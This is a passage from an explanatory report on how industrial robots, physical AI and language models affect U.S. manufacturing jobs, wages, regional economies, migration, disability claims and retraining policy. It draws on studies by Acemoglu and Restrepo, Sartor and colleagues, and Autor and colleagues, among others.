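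For other factory jobs, the effect depends largely on the worker's other tasks. In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff estimated how much of each American occupation existing robots could perform. Packing is among the most exposed. Robots can do 97 percent of it, and it is one of the few kinds of work where they can compete with people on cost, according to 최's Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (2026).

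A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and check quality. 최 reports that automating all of this work would cost about five times as much as employing a person. A truck plant avoids most of this cost by automating only the seam welding and bringing the panels to the robot. This approach isn't practical for repairing large structures on site.

Maintenance technicians are even harder to replace, because faults vary and fixing them often requires delicate work in awkward places. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff find that current robots can do little general repair work even in highly controlled environments. Each robot a plant installs also gives technicians more equipment to maintain.

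### The shrinking reward for production work

The manufacturing wage premium, which is how much more manufacturing workers earn than similar workers in other industries, has fallen more for production workers than for nonproduction workers. The Cleveland Fed's *Manufacturing Wage Premiums Have Diverged between Production and Nonproduction Workers* estimates that the premium for production workers fell from 12 percent in 1983–1986 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. For managers, office staff and other nonproduction workers, it fell from 18 to 14 percent.

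Someone earning $600 a week outside manufacturing could therefore have expected an extra $72 from a production job in the mid-1980s, but only $24 in the later period. A nonproduction job would still have paid $84 more. The Cleveland Fed concludes that training people for production jobs is likely to raise their long-term income only modestly. It also suggests that manufacturers may struggle to recruit because they don't pay enough to compensate for rigid hours, noise and the risk of layoffs.

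The Cleveland Fed attributes the premium's decline mainly to weaker demand for production workers, caused by global competition and automation, but doesn't separate the effects of the two. That explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because the premium had already fallen to 4 percent or less by 2003 and had no lasting further fall when factories lost another 2.2 million jobs between the end of 2007 and early 2010. Weaker unions may also have contributed. In 2025, 7.7 percent of manufacturing employees belonged to a union, a far smaller share than in the early 1980s.

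Production and nonsupervisory workers in manufacturing earned an average of $30.37 an hour in August 2026, compared with $36.92 for all manufacturing employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. After allowing for the hours each group works, this implies that the remaining employees earned about $53 an hour. Most of the gap reflects differences in occupation rather than a manufacturing wage premium, because engineers and managers would also earn more than assemblers in other industries.

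### Automation and wage inequality since 1980

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, studied how automation changed pay across the whole economy. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. They then estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over, which they call task displacement:

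*Task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry × the group's specialisation in routine jobs there × percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income)*

Labour's share is the part of an industry's income that goes to workers, and it tends to fall when machines take over tasks. If it falls by 20 percent in car making and nowhere else, a group that earns 30 percent of its pay in car making and is 1.5 times as specialised in routine jobs as the average car worker has a task displacement of 9 percent. The figure is 0.5 percent for a group that earns 5 percent of its pay there and is half as specialised as the average car worker.

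Wages grew more slowly for groups of workers with more task displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that this displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in relative wages between groups from 1980 to 2016.

Labour's share can also fall because employers gain market power or unions weaken. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the link between task displacement and wages remained after they controlled for both. They got similar results when they used only the part of the fall that they could predict from measures of automation. The result depends on the assumption that machines mostly took over routine jobs, and it doesn't explain pay differences within a group, such as those between two male graduates of the same age.

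This estimate is much larger than automation's apparent share of the factory jobs lost after 2000, but the two don't conflict. The estimate covers nearly four decades and every industry, and includes software and other machinery as well as robots. It also measures wages, which can fall behind even if affected workers find other jobs.

Robots may also make it harder for workers to move into better-paid occupations. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) finds that workers' chances of doing so have fallen sharply since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. Workers who expect to earn less over their lifetimes also invest less in housing and get less education, so the harm can continue after the original job ends.

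### Scoring jobs for exposure to physical AI

Past wages and job losses reflect the effects of older machines. Sartor and colleagues tried to identify the occupations that physical AI could affect if it becomes as adaptable as its developers hope. They used 78 robotics publications to list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over the ground and planning a route. They linked these to the 52 abilities that the O*NET database uses to describe jobs, such as manual dexterity and written comprehension.

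A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 to 4. Sartor and colleagues averaged 20 ratings for each pair and divided by four, giving a number between 0 and 1. Adding these up across the 16 capabilities gives each ability a total out of 16. Spatial orientation has the highest total, 11.75, and written expression the lowest, 0.31. The score for an occupation is a weighted average:

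*Robot exposure = sum over abilities of (ability's total × its importance in the job × the level the job requires) / sum over abilities of (importance × level)*

Suppose two jobs use only manual dexterity, with a total of 7.00, and written comprehension, with a total of 1.06. If one job gives dexterity three times the weight of written comprehension and the other does the reverse, they score about 5.5 and 2.5, respectively. The last step rescales the scores for all 774 occupations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

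Pile-driver operators rank highest, followed by sewing machine operators and people who sew by hand. Forklift drivers and long-distance truck drivers are also in the top ten. University teachers fill most of the bottom 20 places, which also include telemarketers, and foreign language teachers rank last.

Some of these rankings are hard to reconcile with experience. Sewing machine operators rank second, although clothing manufacture has been hard to automate for decades, and airline pilots rank fourteenth. The method measures whether robotics involves the abilities a job requires, not whether a robot could do the job. It also gives higher scores to abilities that relate to many capabilities. Deductive reasoning totals 5.75 and the strength to lift or push heavy objects only 3.51, although machines could lift heavy objects long before they could reason.

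Sartor and colleagues describe the scores as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. They don't account for cost, safety rules or the limits of current robots, and they don't distinguish between a robot that replaces a worker and one that assists. The scores are better for ranking jobs than for measuring how exposed any one job is. A second language model produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.98, but both rankings could still be wrong.

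### What existing robots can do

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff started from tasks instead of abilities, assessing whether present-day robots could perform about 19,000 tasks in roughly 900 occupations. They distinguished robots that work only in places built for them, such as assembly lines, from those that can operate in orderly warehouses or in unpredictable settings such as public roads.

Physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working time, and robots can do about three quarters of them, or 34 percent of all working time. Robots can do most of this work only in limited settings, and they are cheaper than people for 0.3 percent of job tasks.

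If robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, as they have in the past, that share will take about 40 years to reach 10 percent. A 20 percent price cut, or about seven years of decline at that rate, would raise it only to 0.8 percent of working time. The share could grow faster than forecast if physical AI reduces the cost of integrating robots. It is also low partly because tasks that robots took over long ago no longer appear in job descriptions, so the study mainly covers work that firms haven't found worth automating.

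Both studies find that driving and warehouse work are highly exposed, but they disagree about repair. Sartor and colleagues rate the exposure of installation and repair jobs 0.92 standard deviations above average, nearly as high as production jobs, while Legate-Yang and Massenkoff find that existing robots can do little of this work. The disagreement shows that physical AI would have to add the ability to deal with unfamiliar faults. Repair technicians have been relatively safe so far, but a robot with that ability would put their jobs at much greater risk.

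Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also find that employment and wages have done worse over the past 50 years in jobs more exposed to robots. This suggests their index measures something relevant, but many of these jobs also faced competition from imports, so robots may not explain the whole difference.

### Robots and language models affect different jobs

Sartor and colleagues compared their scores for exposure to robots with an older index of exposure to language models, built by a similar method. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, the two rankings are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.93. Construction is the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models, while computer and mathematical jobs are among the least exposed to robots and the most exposed to language models.

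Tests of language models broadly support the older index. Sartor and colleagues cite evaluations by Mertens and colleagues in which experienced workers judged AI output on tasks from their own fields. The results imply that models could complete 12 percent of construction tasks acceptably without human edits, compared with 52 percent of computer and mathematical tasks. The models tested date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

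The exposure scores below are averages for each occupation's broad group, in standard deviations from the mean. The pay figures are 2025 medians for manufacturing from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with two exceptions. The figure for packaging machine operators is an average from the bureau's *A look at manufacturing occupations for National Manufacturing Day* (2025), and the figure for customer service representatives covers all industries. Some rows give the change for a wider group of manufacturing jobs between 2015 and 2025.

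| Occupation | Robot exposure | Language-model exposure | Change in employment | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production helpers | 0.98 | −0.80 | −53%, 2014–2024 | $39,340 |
| Packaging machine operators | 0.98 | −0.80 | −244,000 for all production jobs | $44,630 |
| Team assemblers | 0.98 | −0.80 | −244,000 for all production jobs | $46,140 |
| Inspectors and testers | 0.98 | −0.80 | +13% from the 2018 archive to 2025 | $49,270 |
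| Machinists | 0.98 | −0.80 | −23% from the 2018 archive to 2025 | $58,540 |
| Hand packers | 1.01 | −0.73 | −18%, 2014–2024 | – |
| Purchasing agents | −1.03 | 1.19 | +358,000 for all management and business jobs | $77,890 |
| Customer service representatives | −0.69 | 0.69 | −3.7% since 2023 | – |

Helpers and inspectors belong to the same highly exposed group, but the number of helpers fell by half while the number of inspectors rose. Machinists are the best paid of the production workers in the table and their numbers also fell, so low pay doesn't fully explain the losses. Purchasing agents belong to one of the groups most exposed to language models, but manufacturers have been adding business jobs. Group scores like these are therefore a poor guide to what has happened to a particular occupation, though most of these changes came before firms used language models widely.

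### Differences by schooling, pay, sex and age

Exposure to robots falls steeply with education. When Sartor and colleagues divided occupations into 20 equal groups by the education they require, average exposure fell from 0.85 in the lowest group to −1.22 in the highest. Exposure fell less with pay, from 0.23 in the lowest-paid group to −0.65 in the highest-paid. Many of the lowest-paid jobs are in food service and personal care, where exposure is close to average, while some highly exposed workers, such as pilots, are well paid. Exposure to language models generally rises with both education and pay.

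Men are more exposed to robots than women because they hold more of the jobs in construction, transport and production. Average exposure was 1.11 in the occupations with the fewest women and −0.48 in those with the most. Sartor and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure and the share of Black or white workers in an occupation, and exposure declined only modestly as the share of Asian workers rose.

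The German research on robots and the American payroll data on office jobs both suggest that automation harms young people looking for a first job more than it harms workers who already have one, though neither robot index measures exposure by age.

Someone who loses a production job may not escape automation by retraining for office work, which is more exposed to language models. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that robots or language models could affect about 80 percent of job tasks, weighted by working time. Most of the rest involves close contact with other people or physical skills that robots lack.

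## Which regions bear the effects

Robots and language models affect different occupations, so they also affect different places. Industrial robots cluster in the car-making towns of the Midwest and the South, while exposure to language models is highest in large cities with many offices. Robots spread early enough for economists to track local populations, house prices and careers for years afterwards, but the regional evidence on language models is still mostly about exposure.

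### Robots in the Midwest and the South

More than half of the country's 233,305 industrial robots in 2015 were in ten Midwestern and Southern states, according to Brookings' *Where the robots are*. Michigan had nearly 28,000, Ohio 20,400 and Indiana 19,400, while the entire West had 13 percent of the total. Detroit had the most of any metropolitan area, over 15,000, but several much smaller places had more per worker.

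| Metropolitan area | Robots per thousand workers, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Kokomo, Indiana | 35.2 |
| Elkhart, Indiana | 25.9 |
| Morristown, Tennessee | 16.6 |
| Toledo, Ohio | 9 |
| Detroit, Michigan | 8.5 |
| Grand Rapids, Michigan | 6.3 |
| Nashville, Tennessee | 4.8 |

In 253 of the 382 metropolitan areas, the figure was below two.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's ranking of commuting zones is even more concentrated. Seven of the ten zones most exposed to robots between 1993 and 2007 are in Michigan, including Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw. The others are Defiance and Lorain in Ohio, and Wilmington in Delaware. Detroit's exposure was about nine robots per thousand workers higher than that of West Palm Beach, Florida, one of the least exposed zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the local share of people with a job by 0.45 percentage points. At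 that rate, the share would have fallen about 4 points more in Detroit than in West Palm Beach. The estimated effect is slightly larger when the ten most exposed zones are excluded, so these zones don't drive the national pattern.

Both rankings estimate the number of robots from a place's industries, but the Census Bureau counts them directly in its factory survey. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) uses the survey's answers from about 35,000 plants for 2018. The 10 percent of urban areas with the most robots had over 77 percent of all the robots, and half of all urban areas had almost none.

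Industry explains only part of this concentration. Among plants that make cars and other transport equipment, an average of 39 percent used robots in the quarter of states with the highest rates, compared with less than 1 percent in the quarter with the lowest. Estimates based on industry alone therefore overstate robot use in many places that have few or no robots and understate it in the places that use them most.

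Brynjolfsson and colleagues call an urban area a robot hub if its plants use robots much more than its mix of industries would predict. An area with at least one robot integrator, a company that installs and programs robots, was 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be a hub. Integrators may make robots easier to adopt, but they have good reason to open where factories already use robots. Hubs also had higher union membership. This could mean that firms automate to avoid paying union wages, or that unions help train workers for the new machines. The data are consistent with both explanations.

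### Exposure to physical AI and language models

Physical AI could affect a different set of places. Sartor and colleagues scored counties by combining each industry's robot exposure with its 2019 employment in the county. The most exposed industries are logging, trucking and coal mining, and no branch of car making is in the top 20. Nationally, 18 percent of workers are in highly exposed industries. The share is 31 percent in Wyoming, 28 percent in North Dakota, 24 percent in Kentucky and 23 percent in Indiana, compared with 12 percent in New York State and 7 percent in the District of Columbia. Indiana therefore ranks high both for the robots it already has and for exposure to physical AI.

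Exposure to language models is more common than exposure to robots, with 43 percent of workers in industries highly exposed to language models. In New York City that share is 58 percent, and 62 percent of the city's workers are in industries with low exposure to robots. Washington, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area are similar.

Few places can score high on both measures, because the jobs most exposed to robots tend to be the least exposed to language models. But a county's average can hide two exposed groups. If half of its workers drive trucks and half work in law firms, the county may look ordinary on both measures even though nearly all of them are exposed to one technology or the other. Large car-making areas such as Detroit and Nashville are the most likely to have many workers in both groups, since they combine dense robot use with big-city office work.

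AI exposure scores don't measure adoption, and they vary less from place to place than robot use does. New York City's share of workers highly exposed to language models is only about a third above the national figure, while Kokomo has more than 17 times as many robots per worker as most metropolitan areas. If firms adopt AI as unevenly as factories adopted robots, its effects will be more concentrated than the exposure maps suggest.

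Brookings finds it somewhat reassuring that many exposed jobs, such as clerical work, exist almost everywhere, so a clerk who loses one may find another nearby. This is true if one employer automates, but much less so if the hospital, the insurer and the town hall all stop hiring clerks in the same few years.

### From the plant to the rest of the town

Suppose a plant cuts 100 jobs that each paid $50,000 a year. If unemployment benefits and new jobs replace 40 percent of the lost pay, the workers' households have $3 million less to spend each year. If they would have spent half of that locally, and local businesses employ one person for every $60,000 of sales, shops, restaurants and repair firms lose another 25 jobs.

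Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply much larger losses, with nearly two jobs lost outside manufacturing for each one lost inside it. Lower spending by displaced workers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lower wages for people who kept their jobs would also have reduced spending, and builders have less work where fewer people move in.

*Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) compares the effects of robots and Chinese imports on the same 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2015. The table shows the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, which for robots is 0.72 per thousand workers. The figures for employment and population are per decade, and those for arrivals and house prices cover 2000 to 2015.

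| Outcome | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Factory employment | −1.37% | −5.36% |
| Employment outside manufacturing | Fell by a similar percentage | No overall fall |
| Growth of working-age population | −0.56 points | No clear change |
| People moving in | −1.76% | No clear change |
| House prices | −2.55% | No clear change |

The sizes of the two shocks aren't directly comparable, but their effects outside manufacturing differed markedly. Robots reduced employment in retail and in business and professional services, while imports did not. In places that already specialised in services, imports were followed by job growth. In a model by Faber and colleagues, a difference in cost savings is enough to explain this, because the productivity effect is smaller when a change saves less.

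### Why people do not simply move

Faber and colleagues found that robots slowed local population growth because fewer people moved in, while departures did not increase. One more robot per thousand workers reduced growth in a commuting zone's working-age population by 0.78 percentage points per decade, compared with average growth of 9.3 percent. Economists have traditionally expected people to leave a place that loses jobs, which would reduce competition for the remaining work.

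Extrapolated to the whole country, Faber and colleagues' estimate implies that each robot kept almost four working-age people from moving to the area that used it. The figure excludes effects common to all areas. The result is not settled, since Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of migration were imprecise and varied with the method. Faber and colleagues attribute the difference to their fuller population counts and more flexible controls.

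The response came mainly from people with more education, who were more than twice as likely to change their plans. Many of them would have taken the kinds of jobs outside manufacturing that robots had made scarcer. Earlier research found that less-educated workers, by contrast, seldom leave after a local downturn. Many residents of manufacturing regions were also born in the state where they live and may be reluctant to leave.

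Falling house prices can make it even harder to leave. One more robot per thousand workers lowered house prices by about 3.5 percent, so the owner of a $150,000 house would have roughly $5,300 less to put towards a home elsewhere. Cheaper housing also makes it easier for people with low incomes to stay.

If AI reduces demand for office workers, more of the adjustment may come through migration, because graduates move more readily. The damage might then appear in New York or Boston as fewer young people moving in, which wouldn't raise the local unemployment rate.

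### Places that recovered and workers who did not

For the import shock, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) follows workers as well as places, using linked Census Bureau records of individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It compares commuting zones with more and less exposure to the growth in Chinese imports after 2000. The figures below are for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than another.

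| Change since 2000, relative to less exposed places | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, as a share of the working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Other jobs, same measure | +0.5 points | +3.5 points |
| All jobs, same measure | −0.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Share of current working-age residents with a job | −1.4 points | Just over −1 point |

The loss of factory jobs amounted to about one manufacturing worker in seven, and it was still growing in 2019. Gains in other jobs more than made up for the loss, but only after 2010.

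The last two rows of the table can both be true because a place can gain jobs while the proportion of its working-age people with a job falls. For example, a place with 100,000 working-age people and 70,000 jobs might gain 2,100 jobs while its working-age population grows by 5 percent, roughly the main estimate for an exposed place. It would then have 72,100 jobs for 105,000 people, and the proportion with a job would fall from 70 to 68.7 percent.

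Autor and colleagues attribute the recovery in employment almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs in these places, and very little of it to former factory workers. More than half of the added jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Women accounted for nearly three quarters of the net increase in employment.

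People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or to take lower-paid work outside manufacturing. They were also less likely to be working in another commuting zone. Most stayed in the labour force, but on average they never fully recovered their lost earnings. The effects were worst for people without a degree and for those who had already been earning little.

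The number of jobs in these places had recovered by 2019, but many of the original workers had not. Some of the new jobs existed partly because those workers were growing old and needed care.

The recovery of places hurt by imports may not be a good guide to places that adopted robots. It depended on newcomers and growth in services, and Faber and colleagues found that robots reduced both. However, the later robot studies found employment gains in robot-exposed places after about 2010, when the places hurt by imports also began to recover.

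### Disability and health

Factory workers who lose their jobs sometimes leave the labour force through federal disability insurance, as many did after the growth in Chinese imports. Robots, by contrast, seem to have reduced disability applications, at least in recent years. The average commuting zone gained 2.32 robots per thousand workers between 2004 and 2016. Altindag and colleagues estimate that this increase led to about 19 fewer applications a year per 100,000 working-age residents, or 35,000 fewer across the 557 zones they studied.

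The estimated saving in disability and Medicare benefits is $3.4 billion for each year's applications, with a margin of error from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. The saving is spread over many future years, and the estimate assumes that the people who didn't apply would have been about as likely to qualify as those who applied because of the 2007 to 2009 recession.

One explanation is that robots took over work that injures people. Altindag and colleagues cite Gihleb and others (2022), who found that robots reduced workplace injuries in the United States and Germany. Another explanation is that older workers in these places kept their jobs. One more robot per thousand workers raised the share of people aged 55 to 64 with a job by 0.28 percentage points. The fall in applications appears only in periods that end in 2015 or later, when employment in these places was rising.

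Other health findings are less favourable. O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) found more drug overdose deaths in American areas with more robots, and a Norwegian study found that robots increased sick leave among factory workers. These results don't necessarily conflict with the fall in injuries, because a robot can spare the remaining welders back pain even if those it replaced lose their income and daily routine.

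### Who could adapt to losing an office job

Two people in equally exposed jobs can face very different risks. Brookings cites *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, 2026), which combines exposure to AI with a measure of how well people could cope if they lost their jobs. The measure takes account of savings, age, transferable skills and the local job market.

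A laid-off worker with savings can search for longer and doesn't have to accept the first offer. A younger worker has more years to earn back the cost of retraining. Someone whose skills suit several occupations can apply for more vacancies, and a large local job market is more likely to have those vacancies within commuting distance.

By these criteria, a 30-year-old programmer in Boston with a year's pay in the bank is well placed to cope with losing a job, however exposed that job is. Coping would be harder for a 58-year-old records clerk in a small town, with little saved and few other office employers nearby. The regions most exposed to language models may therefore not be those where losing a job does the most harm. New York and the Bay Area have many exposed workers but also many other employers.

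Past experience is a reason for caution about this conclusion. Manufacturing regions also had other employers in 2000, but many former factory workers still ended up in worse jobs. Measures of adaptability cover workers' resources before they lose their jobs, so they can't show what work will be available if many people with the same skills are looking at once.

### Where the new plants are

Reshoring would most help people who lost factory jobs if the new plants opened near them. Job losses from robots were concentrated in the industrial Midwest, and those from Chinese imports in the Southeast and Northeast. Two of the largest recent projects, TSMC's chip plants in Arizona and Panasonic's battery factory in De Soto, Kansas, are outside these regions. Two projects don't establish a pattern, and car makers such as BMW have invested in the South. But companies choosing sites must consider land,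 power, suppliers and state subsidies, and they have no particular reason to favour towns where a different industry closed decades ago.

Michigan, the state with the most robots, lost 2,500 factory jobs between April and November 2025, after the new tariffs began, according to Brookings. In places such as Lansing and Flint, people could once go straight from high school to a well-paid job at a car plant. Brookings argues that those jobs won't return, and cites a Georgetown University finding that, of the jobs created since the 2007 to 2009 recession that can support a family, 99 percent require education or training after high school.

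A new plant in a town that lost factory jobs can open too late for the workers who lost them. Someone who was 45 when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 is now about 70. The plant may still benefit the town, but its jobs will go to younger residents or newcomers.

### Help for people who lose factory jobs

Governments can direct help to a place, for example by subsidising a new plant, or to workers, for example by paying for training. The import evidence suggests the results can differ greatly, because a place can gain jobs that its displaced workers never get. Autor and colleagues note that economists have done little to test whether subsidies for particular places reduce the harm from imports.

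The value of training depends on the job it leads to. By the Cleveland Fed's latest estimate of the wage premium, someone who could earn $600 a week in another industry would earn only about $1,250 more a year in a production job. A $10,000 course would take eight years to pay for itself, even if every trainee found a factory job. Training for a technician's job could pay much better, but it takes longer, and a worker in their late fifties has few years left to benefit.

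Some federal assistance has been reserved for people who lost their jobs to imports. A welder replaced by a robot would not qualify for it, even though it is often hard to tell whether imports or automation caused a job loss.

Disability insurance is the most expensive alternative to a new job. On the figures Altindag and colleagues use, each award costs the federal government an average of $233,500 in disability and Medicare benefits. They also cite research finding that people who receive benefits work less afterwards. About 42 percent of the additional applications in a recession succeed, so the expected cost of each application is about $100,600, including processing.

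A $5,000 course would therefore cover its cost to the federal budget if it prevented one application for every 20 people trained. A course open to everyone would be very unlikely to achieve this, because only about one working-age resident in 90 applies each year in the places Altindag and colleagues studied. The target is more realistic for workers in their fifties who have lost physically demanding jobs and already have health problems, if the training leads to work they can still do.
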